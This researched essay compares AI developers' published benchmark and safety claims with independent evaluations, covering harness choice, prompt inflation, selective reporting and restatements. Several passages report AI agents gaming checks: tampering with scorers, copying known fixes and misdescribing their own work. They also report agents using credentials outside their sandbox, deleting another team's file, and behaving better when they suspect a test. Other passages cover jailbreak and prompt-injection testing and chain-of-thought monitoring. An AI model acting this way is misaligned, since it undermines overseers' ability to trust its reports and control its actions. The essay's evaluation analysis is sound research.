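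OpenAI had argued for such a change in July, after the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. On the public games, preserving the reasoning and condensing the history raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to a sixth. OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, so it argued that the higher score better reflects real use.

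François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he objected to harnesses built for the test or containing knowledge of its format, but not to general settings that every customer can use. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings, but thought the differences were acceptable if providers clearly report their settings and costs.

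OpenAI's argument is sound for a customer who wants to know what the product can do. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because all of them get the same minimal interface. ARC Prize now publishes both scores for this reason. It ran both tests itself, so neither score is a self-report, and the developer chooses only which one to advertise. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, led with the 99.9% score.

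That choice affected how people understood the progress between models. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) describes a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% with the adapter and Sol's 7.8% with the standard harness. With the standard harness for both, the improvement is 55 points instead of 92. Readers can easily make this comparison by accident because ARC Prize's *Results* list 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in the same column.

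The difference persisted in the next version. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter in November 2026 and 70.3% with the standard harness, according to the ARC Prize statement quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The harness can even reverse a ranking. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, also by Mowshowitz, gives a standard-harness score of 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, about 9 points above GPT-6.2 Astra, but GPT-6.2 leads 100% to 97.7% in ARC Prize's list of results.

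### Which prompt

A developer can also gain from how the prompt is worded. The best evidence comes from embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can find texts with similar meanings. MTEB, a public set of tests for these models, scores each model with one prompt per task, which the developer can supply.

Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, had language models write roughly 40 plausible prompts for each of 11 tasks and ran six small open models with all of them. Wording sometimes made a large difference. On an Amazon review classification task, one model scored 0.96 with its best prompt and 0.81 with its worst. For most of the models, the published scores tended to be higher than the median score across all the prompts, a pattern Kostiuk and Enevoldsen call prompt inflation.

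They also found scores that were too low. The published scores for the three BGE models, from a Chinese research institute, were near the bottom of the range on several tasks. The developer had used the same prompt for every task, "Represent this sentence for searching relevant passages", even when the task was to judge the sentiment of a tweet, which a developer trying to maximize its scores is unlikely to do.

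A score can be above the median without being exaggerated, because developers often train an embedding model with particular instructions and tell customers to use them. A customer who follows the documentation may get the published score. The median represents the result for a customer who writes a reasonable prompt without trying alternatives. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen note that trying even a few prompts can raise a user's score by up to 10 percentage points.

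The effect on rankings also depends on whose prompts a developer can choose. Any of the six models could rank first if it had its best prompts and its rivals had their worst, but no developer controls its rivals' entries on a public leaderboard. In the paper's main analysis, the largest BGE model rose from fifth to third when only it got its best prompts. When Kostiuk and Enevoldsen repeatedly resampled the tasks and prompts, this advantage improved the model's average rank only from 4.1 to 3.9. Prompt choice can therefore inflate a model's score considerably without improving its rank much.

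### The best of several versions

Before a release, a developer usually has several versions of a model, and testing all of them and publishing the highest score produces a bias even if every test is fair. Suppose N versions are equally good and have the same true score T. Each measured score is T plus a random error, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The highest of the N scores is then, on average,

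T + σ × m(N)

where m(N) is the expected value of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten versions m is 1.54, so with σ = 2 points, the published score is too high by about 3.1 points on average. It understates the true score only if all ten errors are negative, which happens about once in a thousand times.

| Versions tested | m(N) | Average overstatement when σ = 2 (points) |
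|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.0 |

Most of the bias comes from the first few versions. Going from one version to five adds 2.3 points, while going from 10 to 27 adds less than one point.

The same arithmetic applies to settings. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra once with the adapter at each of six reasoning levels, and the scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%, with a mean of 98.3%. The advertised 99.9% came from the third-highest level, "high". If all six levels were equally good, the best of six scores with this much spread would be about 1.3 points above the mean by chance, close to the observed 1.6. Repeated runs would show whether "high" is better, but ARC Prize's policy is to test with a single run and not to average. Repeating the runs would also be expensive, since each of the six cost more than $17,000, already above the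 policy's cap of $10,000 per run.

In practice, versions differ in quality, so some of the winner's advantage is real. If their true scores have a standard deviation of τ, the average overstatement becomes

m(N) × σ² / √(σ² + τ²)

Suppose ten versions are tested, and the true scores and the measurement error each have a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the highest measured score will be about 4.4 points above the average version's true score. Half of that is a real improvement and half is luck, so the overstatement is 2.2 points, down from 3.1 when all the versions have the same true score.

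This distinction was central to a dispute over Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that the Arena let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the ones they chose. Meta had tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. The researchers also entered identical copies of one model and got different scores, which shows that some of the variation was chance. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

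LMArena, the company that runs the leaderboard, replied that the simulation wrongly treated the versions as equally good, when the best of several different models may deserve its higher score. It also said that it publishes scores only for models that companies release, and that private testing helps developers learn what people prefer. Choosing the best version is ordinary product development, and customers benefit from the part of its advantage that is real. But part of the advantage is still luck unless the scores contain no noise.

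Scoring the chosen version on votes cast after the choice would solve that problem, because the random errors in the new votes didn't influence the choice. This works only if the company releases the version it tested. When it launched Llama 4, Meta promoted an Arena score from a version tuned for conversation, not the model people could download.

An outsider can detect this bias by re-running the test if the noise comes from a model's answers varying from run to run. The re-run has a fresh error, so the outsider's score will be lower by about 3.1 points on average in the example with ten equal versions. The small gaps in Epoch's comparison suggest that leading developers were not doing much of this kind of selection on GPQA Diamond. But if a version scored highest because the test's questions happened to suit it, detecting the bias requires new questions.

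### What the reports leave out

Developers also decide whether to include evaluations by third parties. In November 2026, Türkoğlu's review of 40 release reports for open-weight models found that only eight included any. Even a mention of independent human evaluation was enough to count, which is how the report on Mistral 7B qualified. Of the 26 reports from 2024 onward, four qualified, and DeepSeek V4's did not. The two language models that coded the reports agreed on this item in 93% of cases, but no human had checked the results.

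When comparing their model with rivals, 22 of the 40 reports took some or all of the rivals' scores from other reports, which may have used a different harness or prompt.

Developers have practical reasons for leaving out third-party results. Türkoğlu points out that a developer can't make an outside group evaluate a model before release. Outsiders can test an open-weight model as soon as it is available, but their results come too late for the original report. The review also excludes closed models, whose developers sometimes include outside findings. OpenAI's o3 system card, for example, includes findings from METR and Pattern Labs. The figure of eight in 40 therefore can't be applied to the whole industry.

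A subtler form of omission is to publish unfavorable results where fewer people will see them. Mowshowitz describes the graphs at the top of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 announcement as "somewhat selected". Most of them show OpenAI's models matching the best scores of Anthropic's models at a much lower price, and some include only OpenAI's models. Readers can click through to the rest of the results, but someone who looks only at the graphs will get a more favorable impression than someone who reads everything.

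Results that a developer never publishes are harder to assess. Leech and colleagues call this the file drawer problem, after the drawer where researchers leave studies that didn't work out. If a report covers 10 tests, a reader can't tell whether the developer ran 10 or 30, and would need to correct the results very differently in each case. Suppose a model's lead over a rival varies between tests with a standard deviation of 8.6 points, as V4's did against Opus 4.6. If the leads are normally distributed, publishing only the half of the tests with the largest leads raises the average lead by about 7 points, even if outsiders can reproduce every published score exactly.

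## Do findings about capability scores carry over to safety claims?

The gap of 0 to 2 points between developers' and outsiders' scores comes from a science test on which every developer wants a high score. It may not hold for safety claims. Developers have different incentives on safety tests, they publish few safety results that an outsider can match, and many safety claims are not numerical.

### When a low score looks good

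A developer that wants to advertise a model's coding ability tries to raise its score by tuning the harness, allowing many attempts and paying for a lot of computing power. On a test of whether the model can break into a network or help build a biological weapon, a low score is reassuring, and a high score may oblige the developer to add safeguards or delay the release. The developer then has a reason to put less effort into elicitation, and it can do so without falsifying anything. For example, if a model has a 20% chance of solving a hacking challenge on each independent attempt, its expected score is 93% with 12 attempts, counting any success as a solve, but 20% with one.

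Suppose an outsider puts the same moderate effort into testing a model on coding and on hacking, while the developer tries harder than the outsider on coding and less hard on hacking.

| | Coding test | Hacking test |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's score | 64% | 54% |
| Outsider's score | 60% | 60% |
| Plain difference (points) | +4 | −6 |
| Sign s | +1 | −1 |
| Reporting gap (points) | +4 | +6 |

The developer has overstated the model's ability on one test and understated it on the other, and both errors make the model look better. The plain differences average −1 point, which looks like slight understatement. The reporting gap, which counts errors in the developer's favor as positive, averages +5 points. A database that pools both kinds of test without adjusting the sign this way would hide most of the bias.

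Weak testing by the outsider also shifts the gap in opposite directions on the two tests. Suppose the developer elicits the model fully and reports 60% on both, while the outsider uses a poorer harness and gets only 55%. The gap is +5 points on the coding test, where the developer appears to overstate the model's ability, and −5 on the hacking test, where it appears cautious. If the developer's elicitation on the hacking test is equally poor, both sides report 55% and the gap is zero, even though both have underestimated the danger.

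Outsiders often test under worse conditions than developers do. According to Brundage and colleagues, outsiders rarely have access for more than a few weeks, sometimes only days, and have a fraction of the developer's computing budget and staff. A sound score for a dangerous capability shows only the minimum a model can do, so the higher of two such scores is usually the better guide.

Developers also have incentives to find and report dangerous capabilities. A developer may want to impress security customers with its model's hacking skill, and it will share the blame if a capability it missed leads to an attack. It can also test versions of the model that don't refuse harmful requests, which outsiders often can't get. The direction of the bias therefore has to be measured, but there are few matched pairs of developer and independent results for dangerous capabilities.

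Refusals complicate any such comparison, because a model that declines a hacking task scores the same as one that fails it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) switched off the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra when testing it on a simulated company network. The results therefore do not reflect how the model performs in public use, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). A developer's score with safeguards on would not be directly comparable to an outsider's score with safeguards off, even on identical tasks.

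### GLM-5.2

GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers capability and safety, and lists what Z.ai had reported on each.

| Area | What Z.ai reported | What CAISI found |
|---|---|---|
| Science and mathematics | Scores on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026 | Reproduced both |
| Coding | Strongest open model, roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Probably the strongest open model, but well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench |
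| Hacking ability | Nothing | Similar to Opus 4.6 |
| Agent security | Nothing | Probably harder to hijack than other open models |
| Safeguards | Nothing | Mixed |

Z.ai published comparable results only for capability. The reporting gap is therefore undefined in the other three areas, and a study that left them out would describe Z.ai's reporting only where Z.ai had chosen to report.

The safeguard results also show that Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, could have published only the more favorable result and still been accurate. CAISI gave the model 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with an openly malicious purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around refusals. But it never refused on 10 other tasks, which required it to develop a working exploit over many steps and had no openly malicious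 framing.

The model answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones. CAISI measured whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether its answers were correct.

The result of a safeguard test depends on the strength of the attack, much as the result of a capability test depends on elicitation. CAISI tried to hijack GLM-5.2 by hiding instructions in the emails, calendar events and documents it handled as an agent. None of 31 public attacks worked. CAISI picked the best public attack for each model on one set of scenarios and measured it on another, so lucky selection did not inflate the result. CAISI then used an automated system to search for new attacks, and GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open models but not as long as the American closed ones. A developer that tested only with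 public attacks could truthfully report an attack success rate of zero.

Even if Z.ai had published a refusal rate, it might not have been comparable with CAISI's. CAISI ran the model on its own servers without additional filters, and cautions that tests through Z.ai's service could give different results, especially for safeguards. Anyone who downloads the model can also remove its refusals, so CAISI's figures measure only how easily someone can misuse it through prompts.

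### Two developers test each other's models

In mid-2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models and published the findings that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards around their models so the tests could run.

Each company reported some results that favored the other's models. Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models, although GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in its hallucination tests, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often but made more errors.

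A hallucination score is hard to interpret when the model refuses many questions. If a model declines 70 of 100 questions and gets 12 of the other 30 wrong, its error rate is 12% of all questions but 40% of those it answered. If a developer published one of these figures and an outsider published the other, their results would appear to differ by 28 percentage points even though both came from the same test run.

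A rival counts as an independent evaluator, but it has an interest in the result. A company may also have trained its own models with its internal tests in mind, which would put the rival's models at a disadvantage on those tests. The exercise produced useful comparisons between models but did not measure reporting gaps, because each company ran its own tests instead of repeating the ones behind the other's published claims.

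### Cheating rates

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test's 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was using.

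OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

OpenAI has its own tests for related behavior. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for an earlier model, covers whether the model exploits a planted loophole in hard hacking problems and whether it deceives users about its code. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception". But Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, so developers cannot run the same test themselves, and the rates they publish come from different tasks.

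Comparing such rates for Claude Opus 5.5 would be misleading, because Anthropic measured one kind of boundary violation and Gray Swan measured several kinds of cheating. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain an agent. Opus 5.5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.3% of scenarios. Subtracting this from Gray Swan's 4.1% gives a reporting gap of +0.8 points, which could be mistaken for close agreement.

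On a third test, an unfinished benchmark from Goodhart Labs, the rate was far higher. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 cheated about 30% of the time and Fable 5.2 about 10%, although the two models tied on Gray Swan's test. A cheating rate depends heavily on how tempting the scenarios are, so it has little meaning apart from the test that produced it.

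The reported rate of cheating also depends on who or what looks for it. AISI used a language model to detect cheating in its own evaluations and treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some. If a model cheats in 10% of runs, a developer whose monitor catches 60% of cases will report 6%, and an outsider whose monitor catches 90% will report 9%. The reporting gap is then +3 points, even if both ran the same scenarios and neither monitor raised a false alarm. Checking by hand can also miss cheating. When peralice skimmed the runs that the graders had flagged, Fable 5.2's account of its work made the flags look like errors, but a closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its own solutions.

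Estimating low failure rates takes more data than estimating test scores. Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5's cheating rate, so Gray Swan's test could not distinguish a true rate of 2% from one of 6%. Those rates differ by only 4 points, but a model at 6% would cheat three times as often as one at 2%, so a ratio is more informative than a subtraction when both rates are low. A developer that sees no failures in 300 independent runs can rule out only rates above about 1%.

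Measured safety also depends on the number of attempts. Gray Swan reports the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For GPT-6.2 Astra, that chance is 1.4% on requests for help with chemical weapons. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 76% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failure and some requests may never work. Still, a developer who reports the success rate per attempt and an outsider who reports the success rate per persistent attacker could publish very different numbers and both be correct.

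### What developers report about social impacts

In a wider survey, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model, along with 248 later sources, mostly from third parties. They scored each on how much detail it gave about seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. A score of 0 means no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 enough detail to interpret the result.

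Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64, partly because the researchers selected the two groups differently. They included developers' release reports regardless of content, but found third-party papers by searching for evaluations of the seven topics and kept only peer-reviewed work. A paper about bias will nearly always describe how it measured bias. The comparison therefore shows that third parties supply detail that developers leave out, but it doesn't show that the average third party reports more carefully than the average developer.

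Only 8% of the developers' reports mentioned the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. The average score for reporting on environmental impact fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released three years later, though the first figure covers just four models. The average score for sensitive content, such as hate speech, barely changed over the same period, from 1.5 to 1.36.

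Interviews with ten representatives of model developers suggest why. One said companies report nothing about their environmental impact because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". Another said developers often run an evaluation only if it helps sell the product, affects business metrics or is required by regulation. Outsiders can fill some of the gaps by testing for bias, but only the developer knows how much energy it used in training or what it paid its data workers.

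The study measures how much developers disclose, not whether their evaluations were sound. It also leaves out evaluations by groups such as METR and AISI, because these mostly concern other risks, such as biological weapons. Its averages therefore can't be used to estimate the coverage of dangerous-capability tests. Matched results are also rare across all kinds of benchmarks in the Evaluation Cards record.

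### Judgements and processes

A researcher can't subtract one threshold judgement from another, but can classify whether they agree. Each comparison covers one model, one risk and one threshold, as the developer defines it. The researcher codes the developer's judgement as *agree* if an outsider places the model on the same side of the threshold, *disagree* if the outsider places it on the other side, and *not checkable* if no outsider has relevant evidence or the definition is too vague to apply. The researcher also needs to record the direction of each disagreement, because the developer benefits only if it put the model below a threshold that the outsider thinks the model has crossed.

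Suppose a researcher codes 40 judgements and finds 6 agreements, 2 disagreements and 32 that nobody can check. The disagreement rate among the checkable judgements is 2 in 8, or 25%. Across all 40, it could range from 5%, if outsiders would agree with every unchecked judgement, to 85%, if they would disagree with every one. Publishing only the 25% would hide the uncertainty about the other 32.

OpenAI's judgement that o3 was below its "High" threshold for cybersecurity would count as an agreement, since Pattern Labs' tests supported it. Such agreements are weaker evidence than disagreements. One successful demonstration can refute the claim that a model lacks a capability, while an outsider's failure to elicit it may only mean that the outsider didn't try hard enough.

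Many thresholds are too vague to code. AI companies define them in *safety frameworks*, policy documents that describe how a company will identify and manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept. Their thresholds often rely on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, and most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development.

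The researchers scored whether a framework contained certain commitments, including some on internal governance, and did not test whether companies kept them. The median score of 18% is therefore not the share of commitments that outsiders could check. Their standard is also demanding for a young field, although a company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. For coding, the wording of the commitments matters most. If a company promises to act when a risk becomes "severe", an outsider cannot show that it should have acted earlier. This vagueness could also matter in court. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

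Brundage and colleagues also note that outside evaluators mostly measure a model's properties and seldom verify a particular claim, partly because companies' claims are not specific enough to verify. System cards often contain only general references to third-party evaluators, with little detail about their methods. Google DeepMind, for example, frequently refers to outside assessments without naming the assessors. A researcher coding such a statement can record that an outside assessment reportedly took place, but has no outside finding to compare with the developer's.

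Process claims can take the same three codes, but checking them requires access to the company itself. As of January 2026, the deepest access Brundage and colleagues knew of consisted of model testing, some private documents, some of the models' written reasoning, model versions without refusals, private assurances from the company and one staff interview. They knew of no explicit outside assessment of a leading company's safety culture. In one partial success, METR read an unredacted safety document and commented publicly on whether the redactions in the published version were reasonable.

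Evaluators with inside access can find problems that tests of a finished model would miss. In October 2026, for example, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls on all leading AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside them and examine their training, oversight and safeguards. The signatories want these evaluators to keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings.

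Brundage and colleagues think that evaluators could also soften their conclusions to keep their access. Developers take part voluntarily, and an evaluator who publishes a harsh finding may not get to test the next model. When a coded dataset shows an evaluator agreeing with a developer, the agreement may therefore partly reflect the evaluator's wish to keep its access, so a researcher should record the terms on which the evaluator worked.

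### Models that suspect a test

Even a fully independent evaluator can make the same error as the developer if the model behaves differently when tested. In November 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behavior from its Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. Help Net Security reports that in a test with a weakened sandbox, the model used outside credentials or files in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But compared with other recent Claude models, its outputs more often included suspicions that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behavior in real use harder to predict. The drop from 39% could reflect better behavior, better recognition of tests, or both.

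An outsider's test can be as recognizable to a model as the developer's own. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The model may not have believed this or acted on it, so the figure doesn't show that it hid anything.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 20% when it doesn't, and that it suspects a test 96% of the time under evaluation. The measured rate is then

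0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 20% ≈ 1.8%

The developer and the outsider would both report about 1.8%, so the reporting gap would be zero. But if the model never suspected a test in ordinary use, its actual rate there would be 20%. Both results share this error, so it cancels out of the gap, as an error in a shared answer key would. Adding more evaluators with similar tests would not reveal it.

Some early evidence suggests that suspicion can change behavior this much. peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a planted opportunity to cheat, and the model took a shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line to the prompt telling the model that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results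 very tentative. The 34% may underestimate how often the model takes the shortcut when it doesn't suspect a test, because it could have guessed that it was being tested in some runs without the added line.

Comparing behavior in tests with behavior in real use would address the problem more directly. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tried to forecast misaligned behavior by simulating deployment with internal traffic from Codex, its coding product. An outsider would need OpenAI's cooperation to repeat the simulation with the same traffic.

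## What counts as a restatement by an AI developer?

A developer's correction of its own claim is evidence of error even without an outside score, as a restatement is in finance. But AI developers also change published figures without admitting that anything was wrong, so a dataset of restatements needs a rule for which changes to include.

### The GPT-6 Astra launch

OpenAI published its announcement of GPT-6 Astra shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on September 3, 2026, took it down, and reposted it later that afternoon with different numbers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, traced the changes for Fortune through archived snapshots of the page. OpenAI first told Fortune that a software bug had caused the delay, then blamed an internet outage, and finally said it could not disclose the reason but that the reason was unrelated to the benchmark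 figures.

Astra's hallucination rate was 4.2% in the first snapshot, at 2:23 p.m., and in every later one until 3:11 p.m. In the next snapshot, at 5:20 p.m., it was 2%. Several other figures had also changed, including scores for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and for Anthropic's models. By September 5, OpenAI had reversed most of the changes.

| Figure on the launch page (%) | First version | Changed to | September 5 |
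|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2 | 2 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2 | 9.4 | 12.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8 | 78, then 83 | 87.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83 | 80.5 | 83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, recent browser exploits | 5.5 | 11.5 | 5.5 |
| Astra, coding (Terminal-Bench) | 57.7 | 57.9 | 57.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, health questions | 56.6 | 58.1 | 58.1 |
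| Claude Opus 5, health questions | 54.5 | 56.4 | 56.4 |

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the model version, harness and run. It described the changes as fixes to make the numbers its best estimate of how the available models perform. Noise is a plausible explanation for the FrontierMath change. The published scores are consistent with a set of 41 problems, so Fable 5.1's drop from 87.8% to 78% amounts to four problems, and two runs of the same model could differ by that much.

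Whether noise could halve the hallucination rate depends on the size of the test. Suppose each run were a fresh random sample of n questions and the true rate were 3.1%, midway between the two figures. The difference between two runs would then have a standard error of

√(2 × 0.031 × 0.969 / n)

With 100 questions, the standard error is about 2.5 points, so a drop of 2.2 points would be unremarkable. With 2,000 questions, it is about 0.55 points, and the same drop would be four standard errors. OpenAI did not publish the number of questions. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card contains "barely any details about the evaluation".

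Noise does not explain why both models' rates later returned to exactly their old values. A fresh run would probably have produced new numbers, so OpenAI most likely restored the earlier ones. Noise also does not explain why OpenAI preferred one run to another. Reuel and Hardy pointed out that a company can re-run a test very quickly and that a better number helps its marketing. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, was less suspicious, because the model version, computing budget and grading are often still changing in the last days before a launch. He wanted companies to report what changed whenever they revise a score.

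The change to the hallucination rate favored OpenAI, making Sol's rate 4.7 times Astra's instead of 2.9 times, but it lasted little more than a day at most. Only three of the changes in the table were still in place on September 5: a gain of 0.2 points for Astra on coding, and gains of 1.5 and 1.9 points for the two Anthropic models on health questions. A researcher who compared only the first and last versions would miss the 2% figure and conclude that the revisions had slightly favored Anthropic.

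OpenAI explained only one of these figures on the page, Sol's score on an exploit test that uses 20 recent flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. OpenAI had told Forlini that it might restore Sol's 5.5% because the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. When it restored the 5.5%, it added a footnote calling that figure an artifact of a 300-turn limit that customers would not face. The first explanation implies that 11.5% is too high for a customer, and the second implies that 5.5% is too low. Astra scored 39% on the test, which is seven times Sol's lower score but only 3.4 times the higher one.

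### IQuest-Coder's lost points

IQuest-Coder, an open-weight coding model with 40 billion parameters, is a clearer case. Its developer initially reported 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether a model can repair 500 real software bugs that programmers have already fixed. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, an outside developer known as Xeophon found that the test environment contained each project's full version history, including changes made after the bug, so the model could read the human solution instead of writing its own.

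According to aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, a third-party review, the developer had used outdated test images. The developer re-ran the model in the official environment and published a corrected score of 76.2%. The correction removed 26 successes out of 500 tasks. The model may have copied more than 26 answers, since it could have solved some of those tasks unaided. The *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives only the corrected score in its evaluation section, so someone who reads the report alone cannot tell that the developer had claimed a higher one.

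The same flaw may affect scores that nobody has corrected. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain audited runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on a related test, SWE-bench Pro, for Cursor, which sells a coding tool. In 63% of its successful solutions, the model had retrieved the known fix instead of deriving it. Its score dropped sharply when Cursor sealed the version history and restricted internet access. These were Cursor's runs, so they do not show that Anthropic's published scores are wrong. Some evaluators already guard against the problem. According to *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI deletes all history later than the bug report before it runs the test.

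### The Erdős claim

Developers also withdraw claims that never had a score. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", which are questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). Bloom marks a problem as open when he does not know of a paper that solves it, and GPT-5 had found existing papers with solutions he did not know about. The post soon disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologized.

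The error came from a small change of wording. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* quotes an earlier post in which the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that the 10 problems were "listed as open". Weil restated this as "previously unsolved". A researcher who coded only numbers would miss the difference, because both posts gave the number as 10.

A *misstatement* is a claim that was materially wrong when the developer made it, so a coder has to judge Weil's claim by the facts of October 2025. The new results that AI has since proved in number theory do not make it correct. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof, produced with Astra's help, that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart; the best earlier bound was 240. Astra also improved part of a bound on unusually large gaps between primes that had not changed for more than 80 years.

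In 2025, Meta denied that it had artificially boosted Llama 4's scores by publishing results from an internal version. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results, according to Forlini. His admission is evidence of a misstatement but not a restatement, because he no longer spoke for Meta and gave no corrected scores.

### Corrections about safety and training

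The corrections most relevant to safety often concern how a company trained its model. Current models write out a *chain of thought*, or step-by-step reasoning, before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of bad behavior. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, a model may learn to write reasoning that looks harmless to the monitor while still behaving badly. Developers therefore try to avoid showing the chain of thought to the system that scores the model during training.

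Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists occasions on which Anthropic failed to keep its models' reasoning hidden from the reward function. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed a technical error that had exposed the reasoning in a small number of training episodes. In a later risk update on Claude Mythos, it reported a second error that had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. That error had gone unnoticed for a long time and had also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

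The later disclosure showed that the Opus 4.6 card's account of the training was incomplete. Anthropic may have written that account in good faith, but a reader who relied on it would have underestimated how much of the reasoning had been open to scoring. The disclosure therefore counts as a restatement of a process claim, even though no test score changed.

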